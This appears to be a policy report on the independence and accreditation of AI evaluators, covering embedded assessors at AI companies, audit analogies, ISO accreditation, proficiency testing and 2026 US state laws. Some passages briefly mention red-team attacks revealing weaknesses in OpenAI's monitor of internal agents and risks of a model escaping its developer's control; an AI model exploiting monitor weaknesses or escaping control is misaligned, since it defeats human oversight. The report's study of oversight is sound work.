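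Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October, after joining other companies in a White House accord on outside evaluation. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluating Anthropic, but have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

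Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic. But the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to bring Claude to Accenture's corporate clients, which looks like the kind of other business that the open letter's first condition rules out.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in mid-November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a report comes out after customers have adopted the model, the delay can matter as much as a redaction.

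These terms are better than some METR had accepted before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review altogether. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

| Arrangement | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|
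| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | Could withhold its private information or withdraw silently, but had no right to approve the public report |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment risks, October 2026 | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Can require narrow redactions, but has no veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

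Gyges argues that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is badly misleading, because supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't dismiss them. He also points out that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies. He is right about legal powers, since an embedded evaluator can't order the company to fix a problem they report, and the company can end the arrangement. But this doesn't mean the evaluators will be too timid to criticise the company, and their first reports provide some evidence on whether they are.

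### What the access produced

On 5 November METR published two reports on Anthropic. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much faster the company was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data.

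METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

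METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

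In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An evaluator afraid of losing access could easily have left out this public disagreement. However, one disagreement can't show how METR would handle a finding that threatened a product launch.

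Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access helps the evaluator form a view, but outsiders need evidence they can examine. How much they get depends partly on the question. METR's *Updates* records that in October a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research reported that three weeks of attacks on OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had revealed several new weaknesses. OpenAI could repeat such an attack to see whether it worked, but a judgement about the pace of AI research is much harder to check.

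Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the facts about as well as she could. If evaluators publish only verdicts, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies can choose the friendly one. This is a good argument for treating published evidence as a partial substitute for independence. A biased evaluator can still omit evidence, but will find it harder to draw a conclusion that the published evidence contradicts.

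### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what makes auditors honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many industrial plants to choose and pay private firms to audit their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment they ran with the state's regulator, involving 473 plants.

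About half of the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes at once: they assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of their measurements (back-checking). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their measurements were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same period reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that these firms were able to measure accurately, but the old system had corrupted them.

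Honest reports also led the plants to cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. These cuts depended on a regulator that could punish extreme violations. An AI evaluator's report would have less effect if nobody could act on it.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. An AI scheme that copied only the random assignment might achieve much less. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether an AI company's safeguards are adequate, so the results apply more directly to benchmark scores than to broad risk assessments.

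### Credit ratings and financial audits

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The two largest agencies once charged investors for ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare their ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged borrowers, and Standard & Poor's ratings rose to match after it switched. This is fairly direct evidence that fees can affect judgement even when a firm's business depends on its reputation.

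Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act still let companies pay their auditors but banned auditors from selling them many other services. It also created a board, funded by a levy on listed companies, to inspect audit firms.

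The inspections seem to help. A 2016 study by Phillip Lamoreaux of foreign companies listed in the United States compared auditors the American board could inspect with auditors it could not, because their governments refused to allow it. Those the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail or that its financial controls had serious weaknesses. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

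### Which remedies would work for AI?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would probably have prevented most of the FrontierMath dispute. But readers may not know how far to discount a biased opinion. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who were paid more when the estimates were high. When the advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. The effect may be smaller for evaluators, who publish under their own names and have reputations to protect. Still, disclosure works better when it is used to decide who should be removed from an assessment than when it replaces removing them.

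The Sarbanes–Oxley Act generally requires a one-year cooling-off period before a member of an audit team can take a top financial post at the client. American accountants' professional code also requires an auditor who is discussing a job with a client to report the talks and stop working on that client's audit. AI evaluators could easily copy the second rule, which would have covered the METR case. A long ban on evaluating a former employer would shrink the already small pool of qualified evaluators, because many people who understand frontier models have worked at a leading laboratory. Evaluators could instead let recent employees explain how a company's systems work but give them no part in reaching the conclusions.

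To keep evaluators from depending financially on the companies they assess, AI companies could pay into a pooled fund in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay evaluators regardless of their findings. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* takes its model from the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began by inspecting steam boilers, and urges governments and companies to create similar institutions before a disaster occurs. The companies would still share some interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, so they should not control the fund's board. Evaluators would also still depend on the companies for future access if each company could choose its own evaluator.

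Random assignment would prevent a company from choosing its own evaluator and shopping around for a lenient one, but it requires several evaluators that can do the same work. An expert in biological risks can't replace an expert in interpretability, and conflicts of interest rule out some qualified evaluators. If only two remain for an assessment, each has an even chance of being assigned and can probably expect to assess the company again soon. Random assignment is more practical for standard benchmarks, which many organisations can run.

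Back-checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to apply to AI, because a second evaluator can retest the same unchanged model. If an evaluator has improperly raised ten results and a second team rechecks a random fifth of all results, the chance that the team rechecks at least one of the ten is about 89% (1 − 0.8^10). For a risk assessment, the second team would need to see the redacted evidence and state whether it supports the published conclusions. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also stressed the value of repeatable tests alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

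Companies could start with a voluntary version while governments and standards bodies settle rules on independence. Several developers could agree by contract to fund a pool, accept any qualified evaluator it assigned, and allow back-checks. A company could still leave, but the contract could require it to announce its departure, which METR's pilot did not require.

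## How would accreditation of AI evaluators work?

An evaluator can be independent of the company it assesses and still run a test badly. Laboratories that test drinking water or crash helmets address this through accreditation. AI evaluators could be accredited through the same system, and a few organisations that audit or test AI already are.

### The existing chain

Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI), a nonprofit registered in New Zealand, is at the top of the accreditation system. It began full operations on 1 January 2026 and replaced two bodies, ILAC and IAF, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Its members recognise one another's accreditations, so a report from an accredited laboratory in Kenya should be accepted in Germany. The ILAC and IAF marks stay valid during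 a transition that should end around January 2029, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*.

Below Global ACI are the national accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom and ANAB in the United States. To join the recognition arrangement, a national body has to pass a peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditors. It then assesses other organisations against a standard that depends on their work:

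| Standard | What the accredited organisation does | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Tests products or calibrates instruments | Measuring how often a face-recognition system confuses two people |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspects things and judges whether they meet requirements | Examining the safety features of a warehouse robot |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifies products, processes and services | Certifying that a particular AI system meets a standard |
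| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifies management systems | Certifying how a company manages its use of AI |

Organisations that certify people have a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17024.

The organisation under assessment usually pays the assessor, an arrangement that corrupted pollution auditing in Gujarat. But an accreditor that passes bad laboratories risks losing its recognition in every member country, whereas AI evaluators currently face no comparable penalty.

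### What is available for AI today

Most AI accreditation so far has been of bodies that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for developing or using AI. The organisation must assess risks, control its data and consider how its systems affect people. A certifier checks that the required procedures exist and that staff follow them.

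An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish that a model is safe or accurate, or that a benchmark score is correct. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard does not certify products or services. Suppose a developer has a written procedure for checking benchmark results before publishing them, and an auditor confirms that staff follow it. If the procedure never requires anyone to inspect the grader, a faulty grader could inflate every score and the developer could still qualify for its certificate.

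The certificate may not reveal much about management either. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI auditing, evaluation, standards or training. A common criticism was that ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said a company could meet some of the criteria with either very little work or an enormous amount.

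Certifiers must meet a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). Under it, each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training in auditing. The certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, carry out their internal audits under another name, or outsource the certification work. If a client withholds confidential information that the auditors need, the certifier must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the auditors get access. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products, processes or services.

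These rules seem sensible for auditing management, but meeting them would not qualify someone to test a model. A person with one year of AI experience may never have debugged a test harness or checked for data contamination.

Several certifiers now have accreditation for this work. ANAB accredited its first, Schellman, in 2024 (Corporate Compliance Insights, *Schellman Becomes Certification Body for ISO AI Standard*, 2024). UKAS's first was BSI, the British standards company, which announced that accreditation and one from the Dutch accreditation body in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). BSI added accreditation from ANAB in March 2026. UKAS has also accredited LRQA, and ANAB has accredited Perry Johnson Registrars. In 2025 UKAS had seven certifiers in its first group of applicants and 12 more in its second. India's accreditation body has built ISO/IEC 42006 into its applicant checklist, *NABCB's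 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report (2026)*.

Accreditation for examining AI systems themselves is much narrower. In June 2026, ANAB (2026) announced its first accredited inspection programme for the safety of physical AI, such as robots. The chipmaker NVIDIA runs it for companies that build with NVIDIA's own Halos safety platform, so the inspector has a commercial interest in the products it inspects. Some biometrics laboratories are also accredited. One tests whether biometric systems work equally well for different demographic groups, under a 2024 standard (Biometric Update, *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*). The French accreditation body has accredited another under ISO/IEC 17025 (Biometric Update, *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*). A laboratory accredited to run benchmarks on general-purpose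 language models is harder to find, if one exists.

### An AI laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025

A laboratory seeking accreditation to report scores on a 500-item coding benchmark could use existing methods to meet the requirements on staff, uncertainty and most records. The requirements on method validation and impartiality would be harder to meet, and traceability has no real equivalent in AI yet.

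The laboratory has to define what each job requires and show that the person doing it is competent. For example, it could give each new engineer a harness with a planted fault and a model whose score colleagues already know, then check whether the engineer finds the fault while testing the model.

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that follows a standard method exactly only has to verify that it can carry the method out properly. If it invents or modifies a method, it has to validate the method by showing that it is fit for its intended use.

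AI evaluators have few standard methods to follow. ISO and IEC have published a general overview of testing AI systems, and in February NIST (2026) described its best practices for automated benchmarks as a draft open for comment. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to an internationally agreed method, but it covers only automated tests of language models. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it doesn't explain how to build a test or interpret the results. A laboratory that tests coding agents would therefore have to validate much of its method itself.

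Validation includes varying the test conditions to see how much the result changes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that government institutes from the same network did this for two unnamed open models on two sets of hacking challenges. The institutes started from shared settings (ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens and a temperature of 0.7) and changed one at a time. Rewording the agents' instructions made no significant difference. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Raising the token limit to 5 million barely helped, even though one model had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failures on the harder set. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and levelled off.

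A laboratory could use such results to decide which settings to control tightly and where to save money. It would have to repeat the exercise for newer models, which may make better use of a large budget.

If assessors accept a popular benchmark as a standard method, the laboratory only has to show that it can run the benchmark. Assessors could then accredit the laboratory for running the test carefully even if nobody, including the benchmark's developer, has established that the test is valid.

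Measurement uncertainty is easier. The laboratory has to identify the main sources of error and combine them. If a model scores 72% on the 500 items, the standard error from the choice of items is 2.0 points. Suppose repeated trials show that differences between graders add 1.5 points and differences between engineers' set-ups add 2.0. If these errors are independent, the combined standard error is

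√(2.0² + 1.5² + 2.0²) = 3.2 points

and the margin of error is about 6 points either way. The laboratory should leave out the first term when it compares its score with another laboratory's on the same items, because both faced the same questions. The standard error of its own work is then 2.5 points.

A measurement is traceable if an unbroken series of comparisons connects it to an agreed reference. A shop's scale is checked against a set of weights, the weights against more accurate ones, and so on up to the international definition of the kilogram. Nobody has defined a unit of coding ability, and there is no reference model with an agreed score.

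ISO/IEC 17025 allows substitutes when measurements cannot be linked to international units, including certified reference materials and clearly described methods that users accept. AI evaluators could use a reference model as such a substitute. They would choose a model whose files anyone can download, publish a digital fingerprint of those files, and fix the harness and hardware settings. Several laboratories would run the model repeatedly and agree on a score and its uncertainty. A new laboratory would have to reproduce that score before testing other models. Since the reference model never changes, its score would remain usable even if the benchmark's items later leaked. But an old open model may fail within minutes on tasks that a leading model works on for a day, so reproducing its score would not prove that the laboratory can run long tests properly.

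The laboratory must keep records complete enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible to the original. Logging the prompts, settings, responses and marks is straightforward, but preserving the model is harder because its developer may update or withdraw it. A water laboratory can refrigerate part of a sample, whereas an AI laboratory would need the developer to keep the old version available.

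Finally, the laboratory has to identify and reduce threats to its impartiality. ISO/IEC 17025 lets a manufacturer's own laboratory seek accreditation, so the laboratory doesn't have to be a third party. AEF-1, the AI evaluators' own standard, is stricter because it forbids the developer from controlling the evaluator.

### Proficiency testing

A laboratory may have excellent paperwork and still get wrong answers. Accreditors therefore expect laboratories to take part in proficiency tests, where these exist. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, which measure it without knowing the expected answer. The organiser then gives each a z-score:

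z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / accepted spread

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the right answer, often taken from an expert laboratory or from the middle of all the results. The accepted spread is the standard deviation the organiser considers reasonable for competent laboratories.

Suppose the organiser sends out a model with an assigned value of 64% and an accepted spread of 3 points, and the coding laboratory reports 72%. Then

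z = (72 − 64) / 3 = 2.7

By convention, a z-score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, one between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and one beyond 3 calls for action. If errors are normally distributed, a competent laboratory will score 2.7 or more in either direction less than 1% of the time. This laboratory's score of 2.7 therefore doesn't prove incompetence, but the laboratory should investigate. It had estimated the standard error of its own work at 2.5 points, and a difference of 8 points suggests that it made a mistake or missed a source of error.

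A third possibility is that the laboratory reporting 72% is the most skilled in the group. Unlike the amount of lead in a water sample, which doesn't depend on who measures it, a model's performance may really improve with a better harness. An organiser should therefore run two kinds of round. In the first, every laboratory uses the same harness and should get the same score. In the second, each laboratory tries to get the best performance it can, and the organiser checks high scores for cheating instead of treating them as errors.

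Government institutes have run something close to the first kind. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the same network under its earlier name, reported these results:

| Institute | First score | Score after joint debugging |
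|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The three teams shared their code and logs, and traced the discrepancy to how their programs extracted the final answer and how long a response they allowed. Only the comparison revealed that Singapore's first score was wrong by about 6 points, on one of the simplest benchmarks in use.

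The accepted spread determines whether that error would have failed a proficiency test. With an assigned value of 96.2%, Singapore's first z-score would be −2.1 if the spread were 3 points, and −6.3 if it were 1 point. Somebody has to choose the spread in advance, and should base it on how small a difference between models matters to the people who use the scores.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points, or about 21 of GSM8K's 1,319 questions. The two institutes reported uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.5 points, which match the standard errors from the choice of questions. But both used the same questions, so that choice can't explain the gap. The British team may have used different worked examples in its prompt, since only the other two teams are known to have shared theirs.

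The institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts for SQuAD2.0, a reading test, and their scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team scored highest after spending extra time on its instructions. This exercise resembles the second kind of round and shows why an outlying score needs an explanation before anyone calls it an error.

The network has since run two more exercises, one on whether models follow safety rules in different languages and the one on agents. Their purpose was to improve methods, not to grade the institutes. To turn them into proficiency tests, the organisers would need more participants, an accepted spread of scores and a rule that each laboratory submits its score before seeing the others'.

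### Accrediting organisations or certifying people

One alternative to accrediting laboratories is to give credentials to the people who work in them. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, the government's term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. The options were certifying or registering individuals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting firms. The government preferred to start with individuals because it considered the market too immature for the other two.

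Under the roadmap, a consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills the work requires. A certification or registration scheme would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. Compulsory licensing would go further, and the government thought that even setting up a regulated industry body straight away might be premature.

Some private bodies already train and certify AI auditors. Groves and colleagues describe programmes from BABL AI and ForHumanity, and a certificate in AI governance from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. An association of algorithm auditors offers training and codes of conduct. The UK roadmap reported that the quality of the existing certificates was hard to judge, and that none came from an organisation with UKAS accreditation.

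The interviewees in *Going pro?* agreed that assurance professionals need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management. They disagreed about how to apply this and who should award the credentials, and many suggested their own organisation. Some doubted that experienced people would seek certification, in which case a certificate could suggest that its holder is new to the field. One practitioner estimated that the methods for evaluating agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models, so a general certificate might soon mean little. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms.

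Unlike accreditation, an individual credential belongs to the person, who could lose it for misconduct and can cite a professional code when an employer asks for a more favourable report. This advantage matters most when the result depends on judgement, as in an assessment of whether a company's safeguards are adequate.

Benchmark scores depend more on the laboratory's whole system than on individual engineers. The Singapore institute's error came from details of its software, and certifying its engineers would probably not have prevented it. A comparison with other laboratories exposed the error. Accreditation with regular proficiency tests therefore looks more useful for benchmark scores than individual certification. A laboratory could also use individual certificates as part of its evidence that staff are competent.

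### Are the methods too immature?

The strongest reason to delay accreditation is that it could give weak methods undeserved authority. The UK roadmap warns that certifying assurance processes may imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder for firms to update their methods. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees feared that inadequate standards would reduce assurance to symbolic compliance. They pointed to a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law prescribes a measure of bias but not of accuracy, so a tool that is equally inaccurate for everyone could do well in an audit. Other interviewees thought even an imperfect law was useful because it made audits normal.

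Accreditation doesn't have to cover a whole field. UKAS's *Certificate of Accreditation* for one electronics laboratory attests to its technical competence "for a defined scope", listed in a separate schedule. Accreditation of biometrics laboratories also began with particular tests under particular standards. An AI evaluator's first schedule might cover only scores on two named benchmarks, with a stated harness, for text-based models. It would not cover tests for deception or judgements that a model is safe to release, because evaluators don't yet agree on how to do either.

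Narrow scopes also make outdated methods easier to manage. Accreditors can grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory add or update similar methods without a new assessment each time. A laboratory could then move to a new version of a harness after rerunning the reference model and recording the change. It would still need a full assessment to move from question-answering tests to tests of agents.

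Customers may notice the accreditation mark and ignore the schedule. In a British survey cited by Groves and colleagues, 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. People who believe this are unlikely to check which benchmarks a laboratory's accreditation covers. AI evaluation laboratories could adopt the rule from ISO/IEC 42006 and print the accreditation's limits on every report. For example, a report could state that the accreditation covers how the laboratory ran the test and does not establish that the model is safe.

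Evaluators can run joint tests before accreditation begins. The three institutes found a 6-point error by meeting weekly and sharing logs, and other evaluators could start with a downloadable model and a public benchmark. Several rounds would show how much competent laboratories' scores normally differ, which accreditors need to know before they can set an accepted spread. If the laboratories still can't agree on a score after sharing their code, the benchmark isn't ready to be included in any laboratory's accreditation schedule.

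## What does the law now ask of AI evaluators?

None of the American laws on AI auditing passed in 2026 requires an evaluator to be accredited. California will designate and register auditors, but SB 813, its main law on the subject, doesn't make developers hire one. Illinois requires the largest developers to be audited every year, but lets them decide who is competent to do it. Virginia has ordered a study, Congress has a draft bill, and the White House has a voluntary accord with six companies. The European Union has stricter rules for assessors, though they apply to few AI systems.

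### California's designated auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognize AI auditors as experts in assessing the risks of AI systems by designating them independent verification organizations (IVOs). The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. It sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

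Applicants must describe their qualifications and name the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use, which lets the agency question those choices. But the law doesn't expressly require evidence that a benchmark is valid. An applicant could propose a refusal benchmark that ranks models quite differently from other refusal benchmarks without explaining why. The agency could prevent this by requiring applicants to state what claim each benchmark supports and to give evidence that it does.

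When setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether an IVO can assess risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company reasonable market rates, but may not accept payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. It still has an incentive to keep its client happy, and the same incentive corrupted pollution auditing in Gujarat.

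An IVO can lose its designation for misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, failure to follow appropriate standards, or conduct that casts doubt on its integrity or competence. It must also report each year on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. It may leave trade secrets and security information out of the report, but any published version must include an explanation of what kind of information is missing and why.

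The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies will therefore help shape the criteria for their own assessors, although the agency makes the final decision. Ofqual consults exam boards in much the same way, and such consultation is hard to avoid when so much of the expertise is inside the industry.

### The legal protection that lawmakers removed

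The final version of SB 813 requires much less of assessors than the first did, and offers developers much less. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the changes. Under the first version, California's Attorney General would have approved private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. If someone sued the developer of a certified system for injury or property damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so the injured person could try to overturn it with evidence.

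Suppose a certified medical chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and the patient sues the developer. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient has to prove that the developer was careless. Under the draft, the patient would also have had to overcome the protection the certificate gave the developer, perhaps by showing that the certifier never tested the chatbot on doses. That would have required expert witnesses and access to the developer's records, which many patients couldn't afford.

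The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to pay for certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, much as English schools had a reason to look for the easiest exam board. To limit this, the draft required each certifier to have an approved plan for reducing risks and to withdraw certificates from systems that failed its requirements. Its success would have depended on how closely the Attorney General supervised the certifiers.

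Under the enacted law, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is relevant in such a lawsuit but not conclusive. A court can therefore consider what the auditor examined and how well. This seems right while auditing methods are immature, because a fixed legal benefit would be the same for a weak audit as for a strong one. Without that benefit, however, developers have less reason to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary, so its success depends largely on whether customers, insurers or other governments ask for IVO reports.

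### California's auditor registry

A companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer or user of AI needs in order to comply with California law.

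The definition leaves out most benchmarking. A company that runs models through a coding test for a public leaderboard doesn't need to register. An auditor probably must register if it checks whether a developer follows the safety framework that California law requires the developer to publish.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides its contact details, a short description of its services, any accreditations it holds and its standard operating procedure. There is no exam or inspection. In the procedure, the auditor must explain the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy, reliability or validity of its methods. This requirement is the only explicit mention of validity in the American laws described here, and it applies only to auditors that make such claims.

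The rules on conduct are stricter. The audit team must collectively have the necessary skills, and the auditor may not assess its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A person who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, this rule would have excluded the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time.

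An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version dropped this, so an auditor can start talks about a job as soon as the audit ends. The shorter ban makes it easier to recruit auditors from a small pool of experts, but an auditor who already hopes to work for the company still has a reason to please it.

The auditor must give the company a signed report on the audit's scope, results and limits, including any evidence the auditor couldn't get. The law doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Employees and members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry or refer it to the Attorney General.

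The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as having met its rules on independence and reporting. The state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accountants have long experience with conflicts of interest, and their code already requires competence. But a board that usually deals with financial audits may find it hard to judge whether an accountant tested a model properly.

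### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028.

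The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. An outside auditor checks every year whether they have followed it.

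The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists or subcontracting the technical work. The developer judges whether a firm qualifies, because Illinois has no list of approved auditors. California's IVO designation would be useful evidence of competence, but the criteria for it are not due until the day the Illinois requirement starts, so some developers may have to choose their first auditors before any IVO exists.

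A developer and its auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. A developer may still hire an auditor in which a competitor owns a stake. For example, Anthropic couldn't hire Goodfire, in which it bought a stake, but OpenAI could. The report must list any conflicts of interest that individual auditors have.

The auditor gets unredacted access to all the material it reasonably needs, though the developer can make it read documents on site and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the state a redacted copy and publish that copy and a summary, which is more than California requires anyone to publish.

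The biggest limitation is that the auditor judges the developer against a standard that the developer largely sets. The law lists the subjects that a framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own thresholds and tests. Suppose a framework promises to delay any model that scores above 60% on a certain biology benchmark. The auditor can confirm that the developer ran the benchmark and that the model scored 55%. The law does not require the auditor to ask whether the benchmark measures the ability to build a weapon, or whether a better harness would have raised the score to 70%. A good auditor might ask anyway, and the developer is not allowed to make materially misleading statements about its risks. But a developer could still pass an audit after faithfully running a poor test.

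A bad report does not block a model's release. A developer that breaks its own framework or skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that must be audited, bad publicity may be the stronger incentive. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties.

### Virginia's study and the draft in Congress

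As introduced, Virginia's HB 797 would have let organisations apply to a state technology agency for a licence to act as assessors (IVOs), according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Lawmakers reduced the bill to a study. Both chambers then approved it, by 84 votes to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), an advocacy group that also sponsored SB 813.

The act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk are available, how people currently judge whether safeguards work, and what a system of IVOs would cost. It had to examine licensing only if it recommended going ahead with such a system. This order is sensible because a licence to measure a risk is of little use if nobody can measure it, but it gives Virginia no oversight of evaluators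 in the meantime.

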